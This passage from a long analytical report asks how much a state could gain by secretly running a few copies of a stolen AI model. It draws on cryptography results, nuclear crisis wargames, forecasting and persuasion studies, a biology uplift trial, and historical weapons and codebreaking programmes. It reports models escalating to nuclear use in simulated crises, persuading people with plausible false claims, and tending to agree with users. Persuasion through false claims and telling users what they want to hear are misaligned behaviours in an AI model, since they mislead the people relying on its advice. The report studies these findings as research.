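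|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | 60 hours | about 1 billion (estimate) | 6 days | 2 months |
| AES speed-up | about a week | 1 billion | 6 days | 2 months |
| Euler equations | 50 hours | about 0.7 billion (estimate) | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 130 billion | 2 years | 21 years |

The HAWK estimate assumes that $100,000 bought as many tokens as it did for AES. The Euler estimate assumes that each copy wrote as fast as those working on Navier–Stokes, if all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours. Neither estimate is precise, but even a severalfold error would leave a large gap between the first three discoveries and the last.

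On these figures, two servers could have produced both encryption results and the Euler solution within weeks or months. Navier–Stokes would have taken them years, though the problem may not have needed 10,000 copies. OpenAI had the chips available and believed it was in a race, so it had no reason to run fewer. Much of the copies' work may have been duplication, or it may have been essential to finding the right approach. Testing this would require repeating the search with fewer copies.

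Another recent proof suggests that a few very able copies can sometimes replace a much larger effort. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists that OpenAI had convened said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicist Edward Witten thinks ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem stayed unsolved for lack of a few more people of exceptional ability, and a handful of copies might take the place of such people.

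These discoveries all came from reading, reasoning and running programs, without a laboratory, so they give little idea of what a few copies could achieve in weapons research or materials science.

### Selection bias

Companies report the problems that their models solved and usually leave out the ones they didn't, so the announcements suffer from selection bias. Suppose a company announces that its model has broken three ciphers, without saying how many it tried. A state that wants to break one particular cipher might hope for a 30% chance of success if the model tried ten, but only 0.3% if it tried 1,000.

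Companies' reported costs can mislead in the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an early version of Astra. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an older model. Willison (2026), a software developer, took this to be the cost of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If successes accounted for only 2% of the spending, as in Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems, a search that appeared to cost $2,000 would have cost $100,000.

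A fixed list of problems helps because it provides what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls a "denominator", the total number of problems against which to count successes. In cryptography, CIRG similarly urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they devoted to each. This would help defenders as well as analysts, since a cipher that has survived a year of attack by the best models deserves more trust than an untested one.

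Some announced discoveries turn out to be results that were already published. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website had listed them as open, replied that the model had only found existing papers that he didn't know about. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how the researchers withdrew the claim. A state working in secret would have fewer outsiders to correct such mistakes, though a forgotten paper showing how to break a rival's cipher would be as useful to it as a new idea.

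The published record may also leave out the most serious successes. Anthropic consulted the US government and industry before releasing the HAWK and AES results, and asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people depend on. Anyone who made such a discovery would have good reason to keep it secret at least until users could replace the system, and an intelligence agency would have reason to do so for longer. Any missing successes would counteract the effect of the missing failures, which make a few copies look more capable than they are.

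## Experiments with people: strategic advice, persuasion and laboratory help

Strategic advice is useful only if a leader understands it and acts on it, and laboratory help likewise depends on the person doing the work. A method for breaking a cipher, by contrast, is useful to anyone who has it. Researchers have tested advice and laboratory help with volunteers, and they have also had models play the leaders in simulated crises.

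### The "virtual Bismarck"

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) asks the reader to imagine a new country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any statesman or Nobel Prize winner. The country stands for a very large number of copies of a future AI model. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggests that a government could use it as a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who united Germany in 1871 through diplomacy and short wars.

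The adviser would make its owner's other tools more effective. Amodei lists three: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance of everyone's communications, and propaganda tailored to each citizen. He also expects the adviser to improve diplomacy, military planning, research and economic policy, and to find strategies he hasn't thought of. He compares a country without such AI, facing an army that has it, to mice at war with humans.

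Amodei imagines the whole "country of geniuses" as the adviser, so he doesn't claim that a few copies would be enough. But advice depends less on having many copies than his other three tools do, because a leader can take in only a limited amount of it.

Strategic advice involves little text compared with what a model can write. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that President Kennedy's advisers spoke about 260,000 words in 43 hours of recorded meetings on the Cuban Missile Crisis. That is roughly 340,000 tokens, which two H200 servers could generate in under three minutes at the 2,000 tokens a second assumed earlier. If the model also wrote 100 tokens of private reasoning for each token of advice, it would need about five hours.

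However, a few copies can't carry out the advice themselves. Amodei's strategist would have drones, surveillance and propaganda, all of which take mass deployment. A covert adviser would have to rely on the state's existing soldiers, diplomats and declared models, and its advice would have to be good enough to make a difference with those. No experiment has compared a government that takes advice from AI with one that doesn't, but researchers have tested parts of the job, such as choosing a response to a crisis or predicting events.

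### What models recommend in a crisis

Early experiments gave little reason to trust AI models' strategic advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models ran simulated conflicts among eight invented nations. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, occasionally to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it.

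In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation, but the models couldn't represent differences in the opponents' characters.

Payne's own experiment, from February 2026, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced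 a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the accident rule escalated its already extreme choices.

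No model ever chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved giving something up, even when losing badly. These ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Payne suggests that the models' training may have taught them to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The format may also have discouraged compromise, since every game ended with a winner. But a strategist who can't concede lacks a skill that Bismarck was famous for. After defeating Austria in 1866, he insisted on a lenient peace so that Austria wouldn't become a lasting enemy.

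The models usually predicted each other well, but they failed at some of the most important moments. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, but when it was losing a game with a fixed last turn, it often escalated drastically near the end. Before one such attack, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of bluffing might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a threat. Human leaders have made similar mistakes. Payne's games had no human players, so the results don't show whether a human adviser would have done better.

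In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model gives the same advice twice. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. They varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger, and they asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In a crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

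In the crisis scenarios, all five answers to a question agreed only 43% of the time, and at least four agreed 67% of the time. If the models had been equally consistent on every question, 43% full agreement would imply that at least four answers agreed about 83% of the time. The actual figure of 67% suggests that the models' answers are consistent on some questions and vary widely on others. A leader who asks one copy can't tell whether its answer would be the same if the question were asked again. Asking five copies would show this with almost no extra hardware, but asking a thousand would add little more because the copies' errors are correlated.

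The advice also depended on things that an aide might not think about. Three of the eight models recommended nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and that a nuclear strike was one possible response. Seven models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which might reflect bias or a reasonable judgement about a weak state's position. In the crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their advice, so a state's strategy might therefore depend partly on which model it had stolen.

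Jensen and colleagues did not define correct answers, so their results show what models tend to recommend but not whether the recommendations are wise. Both experiments also used models weaker than the best of late 2026.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasts are easier to judge than strategies because everyone can eventually see whether the event happened. Models have recently become very good at forecasting, which is part of an adviser's job. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants estimated the chances of events such as a US state restricting data-centre construction.

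Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning program, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. At the H100 rental price used earlier, $2,000 would rent 16 chips for less than two days. A few copies are therefore enough to produce forecasts of this standard.

It is less certain how these programs compare with the best human forecasters. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute found them roughly equal on its own set of questions. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's team of professional forecasters had so far won every comparison with a team of bots. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, likens recent tournaments to exhibition matches because they don't pit humans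 strictly against machines.

Leaders choosing between policies also need forecasts of what would happen under each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Researchers at the institute expected that AI had improved since then but was still worse than the best human forecasters.

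Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a leader about cause and effect. Suppose countries usually back down after receiving an ultimatum. This might be because ultimatums work, or because leaders send them only to weak countries. Astral Codex Ten describes one possible solution, which is to make a separate forecast for every combination of the relevant circumstances. With ten circumstances that may or may not hold, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. If each forecast takes one copy half an hour, a hundred copies can finish in about five hours. With 20 circumstances, there are over a million combinations, and the same copies would need about seven months. A sensible adviser would ignore most of them, but thorough advice could still use all of a state's hidden hardware.

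Forecasts several years ahead are harder to test because researchers have to wait for the outcome. The Metaculus Cup covered only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage over longer periods. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September. A leader who relied on such forecasts would have been unprepared for one of the developments most likely to affect the balance of power.

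A covert model might also give its owner less of an advantage than these results suggest, because rivals can use declared models to make forecasts too. Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Some events may be impossible for any model to predict. Weather forecasts, for example, are no better than chance beyond about 15 days ahead, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they determine the outcome. Nobody knows how close today's political forecasts are to a similar limit.

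### Why a persuasive model may be a poor adviser

A state might also use a covert model to persuade people, such as a foreign negotiator or a rival country's voters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested how well models persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

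The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the humans did. In a later experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI asked people to donate part of a £1 payment to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

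The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuaders who made more factual claims shifted opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

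The main difference between persuading and advising is that an adviser has to be right, whereas a persuader only needs the listener to agree. A model that fills its answers with plausible claims could convince its own leader of a bad plan as easily as it convinces anyone else. A leader's belief that the advice was excellent is therefore poor evidence of its quality.

The experiment also suggests that a model would have less of an advantage in face-to-face diplomacy. Negotiators speak at human speed, so even with a model advising them during the talks, they might be no more persuasive than a first-rate human debater. This could still help a state that lacks debaters that good, but most governments can already hire them.

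Access to people would limit an AI's ability to persuade the public by text more than chips would. A typical conversation in the first experiment had six exchanges, in which the AI wrote about 2,300 tokens. Two servers could write about 75,000 such conversations a day if the model did no hidden reasoning. But the state would have to reach that many people and hold their attention, and then do so again because the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

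### Turning advice into decisions

Leaders could partly overcome the difficulty of checking a covert model's advice by having it forecast events for several months before they trusted it with a decision. Some startups speed up this kind of test by giving their programs only the information available before some past event, then comparing the forecast with what happened. A good record would show that the model understands the world reasonably well, but not that an ambitious plan, which would be unlike anything in that record, will work.

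Strategy also depends on secrets, such as what a rival's generals say in private. A model trained on public text lacks this information, but its owner can supply it. A state could use a model on its own hidden servers to process every message it had intercepted, which would take a team of analysts years to read, without sending any of them to a foreign company. However, a government can also do this with a declared open-weight model on its own computers. Better information doesn't guarantee better judgement, either. In Payne's games, Gemini noticed the warning sign before GPT-5.2's attack but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

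Leaders may also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the US warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training may help people judge when to trust a machine. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target, then let them change their answers after advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Compared with members of the public who did the same exercise, the cadets were better at judging how far to trust the algorithm.

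This is the nearest available evidence on military people who receive AI advice, but it is still far from a head of government weighing a war, because the cadets were students and the exercise had a correct answer. Secrecy would add a difficulty that the experiment didn't include. If only a few officials know about a covert model, the leader can't tell the rest of the government where a surprising proposal came from. Officials who don't know about the model may reject the proposal, and few people would be able to point out its flaws.

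A leader might instead trust the model too much. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made this error more often with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If a covert model's earlier forecasts had been good, a leader might therefore be less likely to challenge one that was badly wrong.

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which is dangerous in an adviser. Aides could reduce this tendency by asking questions without revealing which answer the leader prefers, or by having one copy argue the rival's side. This needs only a few copies, but the leader must want to hear objections, and one who punishes human advisers for bad news is unlikely to welcome it from a model.

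On this evidence, a few copies of a current model could give a leader the equivalent of a fast, well-read staff, but rivals could get similar help from declared models. Amodei's argument concerns models far more capable than any in these experiments. If such a model existed, and its judgement was as superior as he imagines, a shortage of chips would do little to stop a leader from benefiting.

### Help in the laboratory

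A person who gets laboratory advice also needs the skill to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do biological work that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

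The AI made no measurable difference to the main outcome, which was whether people completed the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further before they failed, but none of the differences in success rate was statistically significant.

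The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core sequence. After the trial, they combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models used were also more than a year behind the best ones of late 2026.

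Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone do a procedure seems to teach manual skills better than reading instructions. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners didn't know enough to notice. On the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check, people who used the models more were not more successful.

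A state weapons programme would use trained scientists, who already have the manual skills and can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why other teams have reported success when trained researchers work with AI. Experts might therefore gain much more from a model than beginners do, but they might gain less from one that mostly repeats what they already know from textbooks. The trial can't show which is true. It also provided a fully equipped laboratory, so it didn't test whether AI helps anyone to build one.

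Anthropic's judgement of a later model is more relevant to a state. In June 2026, the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. If that is right, a covert copy could help an existing weapons programme with work it already knew how to attempt, but probably wouldn't give the programme a fundamentally new weapon. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders would need access to the model without safeguards to repeat the assessment.

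That help would take very little hardware. The heaviest user in the biology trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which two H200 servers could generate in about 12 minutes. Professional scientists might ask for much longer reasoning, but even if each used a hundred times as many tokens, the two servers could support about 70 of them.

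## The record of weapons and codebreaking programmes: how much of the work was ideas

A model's advice to weapons scientists can speed up only the part of their programme that is thinking, so its value depends on how large that part is (Amdahl's law). Past programmes give some idea of the proportion. In the most famous ones, a few people had the decisive idea, and thousands of others spent years turning it into something that worked. Wartime codebreaking followed the same pattern, but ordinary computers could now do much of the work that those thousands did by hand.

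### The atomic bomb

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum arguing that a bomb made from a rare form of uranium was feasible. Peierls typed it himself because they didn't want to trust a secretary, according to Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. Their head of department, Mark Oliphant, passed it to the government scientist Henry Tizard. Britain's committee on atomic energy was about to disband, but after the memorandum arrived, the government reconstituted it as the MAUD Committee. Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry, *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, notes that every history of the period acknowledges the document's role in starting the British project and then the American one, the Manhattan Project.

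Frisch and Peierls had convinced the British government that an atomic bomb was possible, but convincing the American government took longer. Tizard went to the United States in August 1940 to recommend work on atomic weapons, but when Oliphant visited in 1941, one member of the American uranium committee was surprised to learn that its chairman had not kept the others informed. Oliphant then lobbied several leading American scientists in person. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, which draws on the US Energy Department's official history, calls his efforts the catalyst for the American programme.

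Oliphant told the Americans that a bomb would cost $25 million. By the end of 1945 they had spent $1.89 billion, about 75 times as much. The breakdown below comes from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which takes its figures from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

| Part of the project | Cost in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium plants) | 1,188 | 63% |
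| Hanford (plutonium plant) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (design laboratory) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% |

More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and 4% went to Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) separates the cost of operations from the cost of plant, which he takes to mean construction and other one-off purchases. Plant accounts for half of the spending at Los Alamos, so not all of that 4% paid for thinking. Operations at Los Alamos and in the separate research budget together cost about $43 million, or 2.3% of the project's total.

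The workforce was split just as unevenly. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, of whom at most a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos. Turnover was high, so around half a million people probably worked on the bomb before the war ended.

Money and staff are imperfect measures of how much a faster thinker could have helped. Amdahl's law concerns time, and an expensive factory can be delayed while it waits for results from a cheap laboratory. The plants also required a great deal of invention. Wellerstein writes that physicists all over the world knew the basic science before 1945, and that the hard parts were chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how. A very capable model might have solved some of those problems on paper, but engineers would still have had to build the plants and get them running.

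Having a proven design didn't spare the Soviet Union the industrial work of building a bomb. Its spies had obtained details of the American design, and after Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb would work. The first Soviet test still came four years after the first American one, and by one estimate the project took about 600,000 people. Some of that labour made up for an economy that the war had wrecked, so the total isn't strictly comparable with the American one.

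Germany had capable physicists but never came close to building an atomic bomb. Wellerstein attributes this mainly to the programme's failure to grow from laboratory research into industrial production, and much less to gaps in its scientists' understanding. Oppenheimer similarly told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

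### Stealth aircraft

Part of the theory behind stealth aircraft, which are built to be very hard for radar to detect, came from the Soviet Union, whose radars they were meant to evade. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, published an improved theory of how objects scatter radio waves. The Soviet authorities allowed open publication, and a US Air Force office that translated foreign technical literature produced an English version about nine years later.

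The best-known account comes from the memoir of Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, the aircraft company Lockheed's secret development division. In a passage quoted in Greenspun's *History of Stealth Aircraft* (2016), Rich describes how the engineer Denys Overholser found a crucial "nugget" that everyone else had missed, deep inside a long and dense Soviet paper. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026), a posthumous tribute, credits him with turning that insight into Echo 1, a program that predicted an aircraft's radar signature before anyone built it.

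In *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, the historian Westwick (2021) agrees that Ufimtsev's theory was a major contribution, but says that engineers at Lockheed's rival Northrop made particular use of it. Both companies could use the theory because the US military had paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, at universities and on special test ranges. Northrop had set up its own group of radar theorists in the early 1960s. The companies also needed computers powerful enough to solve the equations for a whole aircraft, and electronic flight controls that could keep an unstable aircraft in the air. DARPA, the US defence research agency that started the programme, describes Echo 1 in its official history, *Stealth*, but does not mention Ufimtsev.

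DARPA began by asking five companies how faint an aircraft's radar signature would have to be to avoid detection, and whether they could build such an aircraft. McDonnell Douglas worked out the required signature first but couldn't design an aircraft that achieved it. DARPA had not invited Lockheed, which asked to join and did so under a one-dollar contract. Lockheed and Northrop then built large models for tests on a radar range, and Lockheed won.

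Both finalists had access to the Soviet theory, so it can't explain why one of them won. Westwick attributes Lockheed's win to its managers' decision to put radar experts in charge, over the objections of engineers who thought aerodynamics should come first. Northrop compromised between the two groups and lost, although it later won the contest to build the B-2 bomber, for which aerodynamics mattered more. A covert model could have recommended putting the radar experts in charge, but Lockheed's managers would still have had to overrule their senior engineers.

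Someone also had to make the aircraft. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, said the Soviets couldn't have copied his earlier SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because they couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium. Stealth aircraft needed even finer tolerances, and some of their materials behaved differently when temperature or humidity changed. Designers and production workers shared a building so the workers could tell the designers which parts were impossible to make.

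The Soviet Union had the theory first, and by 1975 it had learned of the American programme from the aviation press. But according to DARPA, Russia's first stealth combat aircraft did not fly until 2010, 48 years after Ufimtsev's publication.

A few copies of a model would be very well suited to finding a neglected paper in a foreign language, as GPT-5's discovery of forgotten solutions to Erdős problems suggests. In this case, reading the paper earlier might have saved a few years. It could not have saved all the time between 1962 and the first prototype's flight in 1977, because the computers and flight controls were not ready when the theory appeared.

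### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park was the wartime headquarters of the British agency that broke German and other enemy ciphers. Smith (2021) argues in *Bletchley Park and Big Science* that the agency soon became an industrial enterprise, while accepting that brilliant university recruits made many of the breakthroughs. In popular memory, Bletchley Park was instead a country house full of eccentric mathematicians, chess players and crossword enthusiasts.

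The codebreaking operation had to grow because, even after an insight into the Enigma machine, the codebreakers had to search for its settings again each time German forces changed them, usually every day. They used electromechanical machines called Bombes, which tested possible settings at high speed. By the end of the war there had been 210 of these, according to BCS's *Bletchley Park*, and the Women's Royal Naval Service had supplied nearly 2,000 people to operate them. Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park* puts the total staff in 1945 at nearly 10,000, three-quarters of them women. Many of them indexed information, carried messages or worked the teleprinters.

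A separate organisation, the Y Service, had to collect the messages first. It ran a worldwide network of listening stations with about 10,000 people. At Beaumanor, one of the largest stations, some 1,300 operators used 196 radio sets, according to Smith.

In October 1941, British codebreaking was limited more by a shortage of typists and unskilled staff than by a shortage of mathematical talent. The National Archives' *Record revealed* recounts that the codebreakers had broken into German submarine communications by June, but that a lack of resources was causing "bottlenecks". The mathematician Alan Turing and three colleagues bypassed their superiors and asked the prime minister for help in *Letter to Winston Churchill* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 1941). Churchill told his chief of staff to give them everything they wanted "on extreme priority".

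These numbers are far higher than a modern state would need, because ordinary computers can now do the work of the Bombes, the card indexes and most of the typists. The attack that Mythos found on the smallest version of HAWK, for example, takes a few hours on a single server.

An earlier British operation suggests that much of the labour came from encryption rather than the number of messages. During the First World War, Britain's cable censors read 80 million telegrams with a staff that peaked at 802. Smith concludes that the spread of machine encryption between the wars made an industrial response necessary. A mathematical shortcut for breaking a modern cipher would remove the labour that encryption adds.

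The listening stations are harder to replace, because a model can't decipher a message that nobody has intercepted. A secret codebreaking shortcut would therefore be worth far more to a state with a large interception service than to one without. Such a state already has most of what else it would need, and would have to expand it only a little, perhaps not at all, to benefit from what a few hidden copies found.

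### GCHQ's unused invention

Bletchley Park's successor, GCHQ, secretly discovered public-key cryptography, an idea almost as important as any from the war, but did very little with it. Distributing secret keys was a constant problem for the armed forces, and everyone, including the GCHQ researcher James Ellis, assumed there was no alternative. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after coming across a wartime Bell Telephone report. It described how the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the callers had shared no secret.

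In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether the same trick could work for written messages, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could. His proof used three enormous look-up tables, none of them secret. The recipient picks a random number $k$, uses the first table to turn it into another number, $x$, and passes $x$ to the sender. The sender uses $x$ and the second table to scramble the message. The third table recovers the message, but only for someone who knows $k$. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who has seen everything except $k$ can't work out $k$.

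Nobody could build such tables, and Ellis admits that his number theory was too weak to find a practical substitute. He described the proof in an internal report in January 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks produced a workable scheme in November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found others. In the simplest of Williamson's schemes, two people agree openly on numbers $x$ and $q$. One secretly chooses $a$ and sends $x^a$, and the other secretly chooses $b$ and sends $x^b$, with both calculations keeping only the remainder after division by $q$. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret:

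$$(x^b)^a = (x^a)^b = x^{ab} \pmod q$$

The two parties now share a number they can use as a key, and an eavesdropper can't feasibly calculate it if the numbers used are large enough. The whole method can be written on one line, and finding it took almost no resources.

In academia, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published their own version of Cocks's scheme in 1977. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ did not disclose until 1997. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead of the public on the basic idea and less than three and a half years ahead on a working method.

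GCHQ gained little from its lead in public-key cryptography. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says that the first military device to use the technique appeared only in the 1980s, after academics had explained it at length. He argues that GCHQ never understood what it had, because soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers. Schneier also claims that the British didn't see it as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, but Ellis's own account begins with that problem.

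Robert Hannigan, a later director of GCHQ, gives a more practical reason in *Front doors and strong locks* (2016). He says the technique was difficult to develop in the 1970s because computer processing was expensive, and that the internet later made it indispensable. He also concedes that his predecessors were not keen to share the idea with academics. When a state keeps a discovery within a small circle, fewer people might notice its uses. A covert model could suggest uses itself, but in this case it couldn't have supplied cheap processors or an internet.

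The episode is weaker evidence about attacks on encryption. A new way to protect messages is useful only after everyone involved has installed it, but a single user can start reading messages with a new method immediately if the equipment already exists.

Nearly four years passed between Ellis's proof and Cocks's scheme, and what was missing was purely mathematical. A few copies of a strong model might have supplied it within days. This is the delay in these programmes that a covert model could most obviously have shortened, though GCHQ would then have waited longer for affordable processors.

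### Language models in today's weapons laboratories

The successors to the wartime laboratories now have language models. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Venado has more than 2,500 AI chips, but many researchers share it and use it for other work, including scientific simulations, so its size isn't evidence that advice on weapons needs that much hardware.

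The weapons establishment that adopted the model already had the results of about a thousand nuclear tests, the last in 1992, and decades of investment in simulation and laboratory experiments. People also remain responsible for the result, and the directors of the three laboratories must report each year on whether the country's weapons are still safe and reliable. A state that ran a stolen model on two hidden servers would get the model's advice without any of this, unless it had its own weapons establishment.

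### When an idea was enough

In three of these cases, the idea has a clear date, so we can measure how long it took to have an effect.

| Idea | First written down | First use | Delay | What it waited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible atomic bomb | 1940 | 1945 | 5 years | official support, then factories |
| Ufimtsev's theory | 1962 | 1983, when the F-117 entered service | 21 years | readers, computers, skilled manufacturing |
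| Public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1980s | at least 10 years | a practical method, cheap processing |

The project with by far the most physical work had the shortest delay, because a rich country at war committed vast resources to it. The American stealth programme was also quick once it had a sponsor. Westwick reports that Lockheed's first prototype flew 20 months after the company received the contract. Much of the delay in the table came before anyone with money decided to act.

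Ideas saved the most time when they changed a decision about whether to pursue a line of research. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum kept a committee from giving up, and the Bell report gave Ellis a reason to look for something he had thought impossible. A covert model running on very little hardware could influence a government in the same way, by pointing out that a neglected line of research is promising or that a rival's supposedly impossible project might succeed. But the government would have to believe the model. The Americans took more than a year to act on the memorandum, even though it came from eminent physicists who could explain and defend it.

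An idea can also keep a programme from pursuing a dead end, and this requires no factory. The attack on HAWK did this for governments that might have adopted the scheme. Weapons programmes have had to rely more on tests. DARPA chose between two stealth designs by putting models on a radar range, and the Manhattan Project built heavy-water plants in case another material failed. The project never used the plants' output on a large scale during the war, so with perfect foresight it could have skipped them, but that would have saved only 1% of the budget.

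A few hidden copies would therefore help already powerful states most, because a state's existing industry and equipment matter more than the number of copies it can hide. A country with no nuclear industry would face most of the costs that the United States faced in 1942, however good the model's advice. A country with working nuclear plants, aircraft factories or listening stations could use a new idea much sooner.

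### What famous cases leave out

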